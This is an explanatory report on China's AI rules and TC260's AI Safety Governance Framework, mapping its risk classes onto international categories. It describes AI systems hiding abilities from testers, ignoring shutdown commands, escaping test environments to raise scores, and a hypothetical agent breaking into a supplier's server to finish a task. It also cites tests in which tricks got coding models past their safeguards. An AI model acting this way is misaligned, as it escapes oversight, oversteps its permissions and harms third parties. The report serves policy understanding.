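# Risk categories in Chinese AI law and China's policy on international AI cooperation

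## Who makes Chinese AI rules, and the words they use

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through general laws on networks and data, narrower rules for particular uses of AI, and technical standards, rather than through a single AI law. Chinese officials also have their own categories of AI risk, which only partly overlap with those in international scientific reports. The differences affect what companies must test for before a launch in China. They also matter to diplomats, because two governments can both endorse "AI safety" and have different dangers in mind.

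China's first dedicated AI rules took effect in 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses the posts or videos a user sees next. Rules on deepfakes and on generative AI followed in 2023, rules on labelling AI-generated content in 2025, and rules on ethics review and AI companions in 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a practitioners' overview, uses "small-incision" to describe this approach of writing a narrow rule for each new problem and basing it on older laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

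### The institutions

The Communist Party leadership sets the direction. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places all lawmaking under the party's leadership. The party's Central Committee meets in plenums once or twice a year. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, Ng ranked the documents they produce among the most authoritative signs of what the leaders think. The July 2024 plenum proposed oversight systems to keep AI safe.

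The State Council, China's cabinet, supervises the ministries, issues its own regulations and sends draft laws to the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). Only the NPC and its Standing Committee can pass laws. The Standing Committee, which meets between the NPC's full sessions, normally debates a bill at three meetings before voting. No general AI law has reached that stage. In its plan for the year, which appears in English in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promises only to speed up work on AI legislation.

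Companies deal mostly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC led the writing of most AI-specific rules and runs the registration and security assessments that many services must complete. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against AI services that had skipped registration, left off labels or spread false content.

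TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits under the CAC and drafts technical standards with research institutes, universities and firms such as Alibaba and Huawei. It also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official but non-binding catalogue of AI risks and remedies. The third version came out on 14 September 2026, according to a notice from Xinhua, the state news agency (*《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

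Two economic bodies also help shape AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, helps write its standards and co-issued the 2026 rules on ethics review. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, supports AI infrastructure and drafts economic bills for the State Council. The foreign ministry represents China internationally. The newest forum for this diplomacy is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that began in Shanghai in July 2026.

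Much of the technical evidence comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute that evaluates models. In November 2025, CAICT examined fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of the models high risk (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

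### The ladder of authority

A company's legal risk depends on the kind of document it ignores. Under the Legislation Law, statutes outrank State Council regulations, which outrank the rules of individual departments. A separate statute, the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), governs technical standards. Guidance and speeches have no legal rank. The fines in the first row of the table come from Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed*.

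| Instrument | Who issues it | Example on AI | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | NPC or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with its 2025 amendments | In the gravest cases, fines of up to RMB 10 million (about US$1.5 million), plus up to RMB 1 million for the individuals responsible; prison where the act is also a crime |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | None specific to AI in the survey by Legal 500 | Penalties short of detention or prison, which only a statute can create |
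| Departmental rule | CAC, MIIT and other agencies | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Enforcement by the regulator, within the limits of higher law; no lawful launch without the required registration |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-generated content | A ban on selling or providing the product or service, civil liability, an entry in the company's credit record, and prosecution if a crime is involved |
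| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards administration | GB/T 45654-2025, on security of generative AI services | No direct penalty, unless the company has publicly declared that it follows the standard |
| Technical guidance | TC260 and similar bodies | AI Safety Governance Framework | No penalty |
| Leader's speech | Party leadership | Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | No penalty, though new rules may follow |

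The severe penalties in the first row come from general rules, not from rules specific to AI. The amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Its one provision on AI development, Article 20, directs the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, but gives companies no detailed duties. The large fines are for breaching general obligations, such as network security, that apply to AI services and other online services alike. Prison sentences are for ordinary crimes committed with AI. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that two people in Shanghai received four years and 18 months for building an app that produced obscene content for profit, and that both appealed.

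Most of the AI-specific obligations are therefore in departmental rules. These rules are binding, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) notes, but under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. This is why the CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI rely heavily on the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and why the CAC alone would struggle to regulate a danger those laws do not cover.

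Recommended standards are voluntary, but they still constrain companies. GB/T 45654-2025 turns the broad aims of the Interim Measures into specific test criteria for 31 kinds of risk. A company that ignores it breaks no law, but must still pass the security assessment and would have to satisfy the regulator some other way. The Standardization Law also requires a company to announce which standards it applies, and the company faces civil liability if its product falls short of them, even if they are voluntary.

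Guidance can also become standards. TC260 published the first Framework in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. By autumn 2025, standards on labelling were in effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into standards much faster than the United States does. But they add that control of politically sensitive content has so far been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. A risk can therefore appear in guidance for years without anyone being legally required to address it.

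In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes, which are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. They direct judges deciding whether a company was at fault to consider which feasible preventive measures it took. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) concludes that documented safeguards will strengthen a company's defence. A record of following official guidance would presumably help too, though the guidance remains voluntary.

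Speeches, by contrast, are addressed to the bureaucracy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish "systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. That September TC260 issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, and in October the legislature added risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law. Xi's remarks probably gave the highest political backing to work that was already under way. Zhang and colleagues report that TC260 had released a draft of its guide in December 2024, and that the national emergency plan of February 2025 already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

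### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate AI safety, which concerns accidents and unintended system behavior, from AI security, which concerns attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, as well as national security, which concerns threats to the state.

The cover of the official English version of TC260's first *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) has "Safety" in the title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name, but the Chinese uses *anquan* in both. Translators also differ over a phrase in Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. Georgetown University's translation of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) calls for stronger "security supervision", while People's Daily Online's English version calls for stronger "safety oversight". Neither is wrong, because *anquan* can mean either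 safety or security. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, used both words in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

That CAICT report shows why he might. It covers black-market hacking tools, low-quality AI content that pollutes the news, and "value alignment lapses", meaning models whose behaviour departs from human values. In Chinese these topics make up a single field, whereas in English they would often fall to separate communities of experts.

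Official diplomatic statements have the same ambiguity. In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Beijing gives equal weight to AI "development and security" and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). The standard Chinese versions of both phrases use *anquan*, which is translated as "security" in the first and "safe" in the second. Readers have to check which harms a Chinese text lists to tell whether it concerns a hacked server, a forbidden political statement or a model that people can no longer control.

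### Three categories of risk, and why Chinese lists differ

The International AI Safety Report is a common reference point outside China. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and China was one of over 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories by how the harm comes about.

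Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money. Malfunction covers systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. It ranges from everyday cases, such as a chatbot giving misleading advice because it invented a fact, to the most severe, loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Systemic risk arises from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy. For example, if employers need fewer junior writers because AI can draft text, some people are worse off even though nobody has misused the system and it hasn't malfunctioned.

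Bengio and colleagues state that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". For example, when someone talks a chatbot past its safeguards and obtains attack code, the case involves both misuse by the user and a failure of the safeguards. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. "Systemic risk" has another meaning in the EU AI Act, which applies the term to general-purpose models that pose a risk of large-scale harm.

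Chinese official texts do not use this division as their top level. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the Framework began with two classes, risks inherent in the technology and risks in its application, and version 2.0 added a third for wider effects on society. The 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025 are grouped differently, under headings such as content safety, discrimination and commercial fairness.

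The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave another list of six risks in an article that the Hong Kong news site HK01 summarised in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」*: damage to political security, stronger cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. The first two fit largely under misuse. Leaks are harder to classify because Chen means Chinese users typing sensitive data into foreign AI products, which involves neither ill intent nor a fault in the system.

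Comparison therefore has to go item by item, asking whether each Chinese entry describes harm that someone intended, harm from a system failure, or harm that follows from wide use. Some entries will fit two of these categories and others none. For example, Chen includes foreign export controls under technological monopoly, but these threaten China's AI industry and are not a risk posed by AI.

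## How China's safety framework sorts and grades AI risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks by where they arise, while the international scheme sorts them by how the harm happens. So a single class in the Framework can contain both a hacker's attack and an engineer's mistake.

### The three classes

The first class of risk in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is inherent risk, meaning flaws in the technology. The first of its four subclasses covers models. A model may invent facts because it makes statistical guesses from limited data, and its safeguards may be weak. Outsiders cannot easily check the rules inside a closed model. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards. Attackers may hide instructions in the text a model reads. A model may also behave in ways its makers did not expect, such as taking system permissions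 without authorisation or hiding its abilities from testers.

The algorithm subclass covers reasoning that people cannot follow, bias, and poor robustness, meaning that performance drops when conditions change or someone interferes. TC260 lists seven problems in the data subclass, from mislabelled training material to leaks of personal information. One is training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Poor synthetic data can compound earlier errors and make a model worse.

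The last subclass of inherent risks covers computing facilities and the operating environment, including faulty chips, vulnerable software components and supply chain risks. TC260 writes that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools, a complaint the minister of state security also made in his list.

Application risks come from using AI. Version 3.0 lists agents first in this class. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. An agent may hold more permissions than it needs, or an impostor may steal its credentials. The agent may also misread its instructions or pursue the right goal by harmful means. Attackers may tamper with the tools it calls or its stored memory.

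TC260 next covers embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot or vehicle and can injure someone if it misperceives its surroundings. TC260 also lists the risks that people become emotionally dependent on humanlike machines and that one faulty unit sets off a chain reaction that disrupts a whole warehouse or fleet.

A separate heading covers damage to cybersecurity. AI helps less skilled people launch complex attacks, and defences that rely on fixed rules struggle to keep up. AI agents may also start attacks on their own.

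The list also covers content and opinion. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary published by the South Korean news site OhmyNews, highlights three such risks: unlawful information that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" (propaganda meant to change how a population thinks) and "information cocoons", in which personalised feeds show people little beyond what they already like. All three were application risks in version 1.0.

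Derivative risks are the effects of AI on society as a whole. TC260 lists effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms, as well as the possibility that AI escapes human control. The framework also covers control under inherent risks, which include a model ignoring a shutdown command.

### Mistaken use, abuse and malicious use

TC260 introduces the application class with three Chinese words for wrongful use. *Wuyong* (误用) is mistaken use, without ill intent. *Lanyong* (滥用) is abuse, or use beyond proper limits. *Eyong* (恶用) is use with malicious intent. TC260 does not define the words there, so these definitions follow ordinary Chinese usage.

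An office worker who pastes confidential figures into a public chatbot has made a mistake. A shop that profiles its customers far more closely than its service requires is abusing AI. A fraudster who writes scam emails with AI is using it maliciously. The boundary between abuse and malicious use is unclear, since much abuse is also deliberate.

The official English translation in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) renders the three terms as "misuse, abuse, and malicious use". This can mislead readers because "misuse" here means an honest mistake, whereas in international reports it means deliberate harm. The translation also uses the terms inconsistently. The entry on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons has "misuse" in its heading and the entry on cyberattacks has "abuse", although most of the acts in both would be malicious.

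### Three versions in three years

Version 1.0, released on 9 September 2024, listed thirteen risks in each of two classes. It had no derivative class, although Geopolitechs' commentary on the second version, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, says it had three classes. Changes to employment and the social order were then an application risk, under the subheading of ethics, as was the possibility that AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people.

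Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It moved the social effects into a new class of derivative risks and, as SESEC explains, added environmental ones, such as pressure on energy supplies. TC260 also introduced five levels of risk and organised its advice by stage in a system's life, instead of separately for developers, service providers and users as in version 1.0.

The second version also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" because the central aim had become keeping the technology under human control. A new appendix on trustworthy AI also began with human control. According to Sheehan and Singer, it called for people to make the final decision at critical stages, and the Framework suggested circuit breakers for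 extreme situations.

The main change in version 3.0 is that it treats agents and embodied AI separately. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why in an interview published in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen said that people in the internet era carried real-world activities into cyberspace, whereas now the actions of agents in cyberspace affect the physical world.

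Version 3.0 has three appendices, on grading, agents and trustworthy AI. The agents appendix is the longest, at nine pages compared with three for grading, and OhmyNews likens its contents to personnel management. Under it, an operator should give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when the agent is taken out of service. The appendix on trustworthy AI is more diplomatic and includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

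The drafters' reasons for revising the Framework have become more specific. The official notice for version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translates, refers to rapid advances in AI over the previous year. The preface to version 3.0 says that AI had moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", cyberattacks had become more automated, and risks were spreading from networks into the physical world. The drafters also mention signs that models are beginning to improve themselves.

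The group in charge has also changed. TC260 led the first version, with contributions from across the AI field. For the second, CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. For the third, Xinhua names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, and OhmyNews counts 26 participating organisations. The CAC has thus kept overall direction throughout, and some of the companies that will have to apply the advice have helped write it.

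### Mapping the Framework onto the international categories

The table applies the international definitions to the main headings of version 3.0. The third column gives the definition that most closely matches most entries under each heading, and the fourth lists entries that belong under a different one.

| Framework 3.0 | Typical entries | Closest international category | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
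| Inherent: models | Invented facts, weak safeguards, unexpected behaviour | Malfunction | Hidden instructions from an attacker are misuse |
| Inherent: algorithms | Opaque reasoning, bias, poor robustness | Malfunction | The 2026 international report leaves out bias |
| Inherent: data | False or mislabelled training data, poisoning, leaks | Malfunction | Deliberate poisoning is misuse; the 2026 report leaves out privacy |
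| Inherent: computing and supply chain | Faulty chips, vulnerable components, export controls | Malfunction | Theft of a model is misuse; export controls fit no category |
| Application: agents | Excess permissions, faulty planning, corrupted memory | Malfunction | Hijacking by an attacker is misuse |
| Application: embodied AI | Injuries, damage, failures across a fleet | Malfunction | Deliberate interference with sensors is misuse; widespread emotional dependence is systemic |
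| Application: cybersecurity | Easier attacks, outdated defences, attacks that agents start | Misuse | An attack that nobody ordered is malfunction |
| Application: content and opinion | Unlawful content, cognitive warfare, information cocoons | Misuse | Information cocoons are systemic; false content that nobody sought is malfunction |
| Derivative: society, culture and environment | Job losses, weaker independent learning, energy use | Systemic risk | The 2026 report leaves out environmental damage |
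| Derivative: escape from human control | AI that people can no longer direct or stop | Malfunction | Deliberate release by a person would also be misuse |

"Inherent" and "malfunction" mean different things, although the table may suggest that the first is the Chinese term for the second. An inherent risk is a weakness in the technology, which an attacker can exploit on purpose. An agent can also malfunction in use, which the Framework classes as an application risk.

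A company might ask an agent to collect suppliers' prices for a report. If one supplier's website blocks access, the agent might exploit a flaw in the server to break in and finish the job, though nobody told it to break in.

The break-in can fall under as many as four entries in version 3.0, in two classes. The closest entry is under cybersecurity and describes agents that pursue a legitimate goal but break the rules and launch an attack on their own. The agent also bypassed a safeguard without permission, which is unexpected behaviour under the models heading. The entry on reasoning and planning, under agents, applies if the agent misunderstood the limits of its task, and the entry on permissions applies if the company gave it more access than it needed.

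Under the international scheme, the case is mainly a malfunction, because neither the developer nor the company intended the break-in. It would be misuse if an outsider had planted an instruction to attack. It would be loss of control only if people could no longer reliably direct or stop the agent, which is not the case when engineers notice a single break-in and end it.

In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 describes such cases that have already occurred, in which models broke out of isolated test environments to raise their scores and then entered real outside systems. Two weeks before version 3.0 was released, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about this kind of attack, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

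Placing one event under several headings is useful to companies because the Framework pairs risks with countermeasures. A company that checks every relevant heading would review the agent's permissions, the model's behaviour and its network defences together. However, the overlap makes statistics harder to compare. If a Chinese agency recorded the break-in as a cybersecurity incident and a foreign agency recorded it as a malfunction, their totals for each category would differ even if they agreed on every fact.

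### Grading a system

Classification identifies the type of risk, and grading estimates how serious it is. Version 1.0 of the framework only outlined this. There, TC260 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. Since version 2.0, the framework has graded risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. The five risk levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

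Suppose a small clothing shop uses AI to draft product descriptions, and an employee checks each one before it goes online.

1. The application scenario is mild. An error might mislead a customer about a fabric, but it is unlikely to injure anyone.
2. The level of intelligence is limited, in the sense that matters here. The system writes text and takes no action.
3. The scale is one shop.

All three dimensions point the same way, so the risk is low.

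Now suppose an agent adjusts drug doses in 200 hospitals without waiting for a doctor's approval.

1. The scenario is dangerous, because a wrong dose can kill.
2. The level of intelligence is high. The agent interprets patients' records, makes decisions and carries them out.
3. The scale is large enough for one faulty update to harm patients in many hospitals before anyone notices.

A reasonable grader would rate this "major" or above. Choosing between "major" and "extremely serious" is harder because it depends on how many deaths are plausible and how quickly staff could stop the agent.

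The grade in the second example also depends on how the grader combines the dimensions. If the agent ran in only one hospital, the scale would fall but the danger to each patient would not. A grader who averaged the three dimensions would lower the grade, while one who went by the worst dimension would keep it the same. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme in version 2.0 as fairly high-level, with regulators in each sector expected to adapt it. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 keeps the five levels and provides for detailed rules by industry. A health regulator and a transport regulator could therefore grade similar agents differently.

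Graders may also lack evidence. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster China Central Television about an assessment system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. Without such tests, a company's grade would depend heavily on its own account of its product.

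The three dimensions suit products already in use better than models still in the laboratory. An unreleased model has no customers and often no settled purpose, so two of the three dimensions would point to a low grade. Yet the models in TC260's box on unexpected behaviour broke out during testing. A grader could give such a model a high grade only by letting its level of intelligence outweigh the other two dimensions. OhmyNews contrasts the Chinese approach with the debate in the US Congress, which concentrates on how powerful a model is. This slightly overstates the difference, because the level of intelligence is one of China's dimensions too, but a grader following the Chinese scheme could still rate a modest system in a hospital above a much more capable one in a laboratory.

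### A preview of standards or a statement of aims

The Framework is not binding, so its importance depends on how regulators use it. Some see it as a preview of future standards, while others see it as a statement of aims that is useful in speeches and diplomacy but has little effect on companies.

The record since 2024 considerably supports the first view. SESEC notes that the draft list of standards that followed version 1.0 kept its three types of inherent risk and four types of application risk. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. According to China Briefing, it published a draft on 15 July 2026, with comments due in September 2027. The year may be an error, because that would be an unusually long consultation and a 60-day period would have ended on the same day in September 2026.

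Regulators can also use the Framework before it becomes a standard. In the Chinese version of the interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. A company that needs the CAC's approval to launch a product therefore has good reason to know the Framework. Wen also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from customers.

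On agents, however, the Framework and government policy probably influenced each other. In May 2026, four months before version 3.0, the CAC and other agencies issued a policy on agents. It already divided the risks into inherent, supply-chain and application-derived ones, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*. China had also issued a standard on agent identity, and The Standard reported on the day of version 3.0's release that work had begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. The May policy's categories were close to the classes in version 2.0, so regulators probably drew on the Framework's terms, and version 3.0 then brought together what they were already doing.

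Some evidence also supports the sceptical view. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to write further binding rules and was using the yearly updates to keep its influence. The rules on AI companions that followed in 2026 weaken the claim that it was in no hurry, but some of the Framework's remedies are weak. Version 2.0 warned that defects in an open-weight model could spread to every product built on it. Its technical remedy, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying, was to strengthen assessment of the problem.

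China also uses the Framework in diplomacy. The day after version 3.0 came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when asked about warnings from American AI researchers, and said that China took AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, ETV Bharat reported. But Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at readers in China. The CAC had released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, and a week later China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations. Version 3.0 also came out during cybersecurity week, which suggests that its main audience has not changed.

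The preview reading is stronger, but mainly for risks that a company can test for and that an existing regulator already handles. Labelling of AI-generated content went from guidance to a binding standard within about a year, and rules for agents seem to be on a similar path. Grading is moving more slowly, and ten months passed between the call for drafters and a first draft. For many of the derivative risks, the Framework is still closer to a statement of aims. An engineer can check whether a video carries a label or an agent has too many permissions, but no such test would show whether a single product had reduced the demand for labour.

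## Misuse: harmful content, cyberattacks and weapons

Chinese texts on AI misuse group together three problems that have little in common technically and that Chinese law treats very unequally. A chatbot may produce text or images that the state prohibits. A criminal may use a model to defraud people or break into computers. A terrorist group may ask a model for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

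| Harm | Binding rules | Non-binding texts |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content, including political content | Interim Measures on generative AI services; labelling measures of 2025, with standard GB 45438-2025 | GB/T 45654-2025; the Framework |
| Crime and cyberattack | Criminal Law and Cybersecurity Law, whatever tool the offender uses | The Framework; a draft export ban of October 2026 |
| Help with CBRN weapons | General laws on weapons, pathogens and dangerous chemicals | The Framework; the arms control white paper of 2025 |

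China's binding content rules govern what an AI company's product may output, while its binding rules on crime and weapons mostly apply to the person who commits the offence. Developers therefore have much clearer duties regarding banned content than regarding a model's hacking ability.

### Prohibited content and labels

The Interim Measures forbid AI services to generate content that incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene. Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, that AI output must also reflect "socialist core values". The rules therefore cover both material that most governments restrict and political speech that democracies generally protect. They also go beyond misuse in the international sense, because a provider is in breach if its service gives an unlawful answer to a student who asks about a banned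 subject with no intent to cause harm.

Safety tests that check only a model's final answer may miss risks in its reasoning. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how CAICT and the fintech company Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 6% of cases the reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of content risk.

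The labelling rules address deception. The CAC and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year. A company whose service generates realistic content must add a visible label wherever the public might be misled. The label is a written notice in text, a spoken notice or sound cue in audio, and a mark on the opening frame in video. The company must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file. This label identifies the provider and gives the item a reference number.

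Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, they must mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they detect only traces of AI, they must mark it as suspected AI-generated content. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, and app stores must check the labelling arrangements of apps that offer AI generation.

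Some users, such as film editors, have reason to want a copy without the visible label. The provider may leave it off if the user asks, but must first explain that the user now has the duty to label, and must keep a record for at least six months.

The rules prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, and from supplying tools to do so. They contain no scale of fines, and the agencies punish violations under other laws and regulations, so the penalty depends on which of those the conduct also breaches. The system works best with companies and users who mean to comply. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can leave out both labels, and a screenshot of a labelled image loses the metadata. The platform then has to rely on its own detection software.

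The CAC's April 2026 campaign covered missing labels, but the cases that People's Daily Online describes concern the content itself. In September 2025, the Ministry of Public Security announced that police in Taizhou, Jiangsu province, had detained a man surnamed Cao. They accused him of using AI to invent and spread a story that two officials had been punished for disciplinary violations. The authorities said he had severely disrupted public order, and he lost his online account. The CAC also penalised accounts that used AI to mimic public figures in misleading advertisements, which could cheat consumers. Cao's story could damage the two officials' reputations, but it also concerned the conduct of officials, a politically sensitive subject in China.

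### Crime and cyberattack

Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes in China with or without AI, and the Cybersecurity Law also prohibits supplying programs made for intrusion. A general coding model is harder to regulate through a ban on supply, because the skill that helps a programmer find and repair a flaw also helps an attacker find and exploit it.

CAICT tested how easily people can use fifteen open-source coding models for attacks. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI dates the first release of the ratings to July 2025. CAICT published the full results that November, and Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarises them.

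The testers used three kinds of task: writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and explaining code in words. They looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as requests for malicious software. They rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

The results for writing code were the worst. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted malicious rewriting tasks in 53.7% of cases. CAICT judged that explaining code had lower potential for misuse.

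These figures show that the safeguards were weak, but the overall grades are harder to use. Each grade combines misuse with ordinary faults, so a medium rating could reflect either. CAICT also anonymised most of the results, so a company choosing among the fifteen cannot tell which two to avoid.

In late 2025, PACEbench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab and other Chinese institutions, gave more reassuring results. According to AI Safety in China, none of the seven frontier models tested could get past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models posed no significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is now out of date. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid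 proposed export ban*.

### Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

No binding Chinese rule specifically requires AI developers to test whether a model could help someone build a CBRN weapon. The 2024 and 2025 versions of TC260's non-binding Framework do include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

On 27 November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Dual-use chemicals have industrial uses but can also be used in weapons. The white paper also mentioned a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. AI Safety in China believes the white paper was the first policy document issued directly by the central government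 to highlight these risks.

The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. Its passages on military AI call for human control of weapons, which is a separate issue from a private group misusing a chatbot. The newsletter suggests that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to the workshop, since Chinese government bodies have discussed AI's biological and nuclear risks elsewhere. This explanation is plausible. A white paper sets out policy and creates no duties for companies, so developers remain free to decide what to test, even with the chemical warning.

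CAICT's November 2025 report, which contained the coding results, did not discuss CBRN risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed their importance. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that people could remove a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new material) and then use the model to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological agents. In February 2026 a Tsinghua University centre discussed misuse by terrorists and criminal groups with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) contains the papers by the centre's researchers. By September 2026 the CAC had also flagged risks where AI and biology overlap, according to the headline of AI Safety in China's brief that month.

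### The dispute over open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of at least some strong models, so the debate over misuse in China is largely about open release.

The case against open models is that users can change the downloaded files, including the safeguards, and the developer cannot get the files back. TC260 adds in version 3.0 of the Framework that no developer can repair every copy at once. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can block an abusive customer or quickly fix a flaw. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate the risks effectively.

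To limit misuse, developers can try to build models that resist tampering, or use "machine unlearning" to erase selected knowledge after training. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that researchers have criticised these methods for weakening useful abilities or being too easy to circumvent.

Supporters of openness reply that defenders need the models too. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users valued DeepSeek's early open models because they were free, cheap to run and easy to adapt, even where other models performed better. A firm that runs a model itself can also keep its data in-house.

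The defence argument is strongest for organisations that have staff to fix the flaws a model finds. A hospital with no security team gains little from a list of flaws, while an attacker needs only one that works. However, a more capable model does not automatically make an attacker more dangerous. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) stresses that attackers also need expertise, computing power and a motive. Criminal tools built on open models have sometimes been crude. CAICT warned in 2025 that people could install one such tool, KawaiiGPT, in under five minutes, but an analysis quoted by ChinAI found it technically underwhelming.

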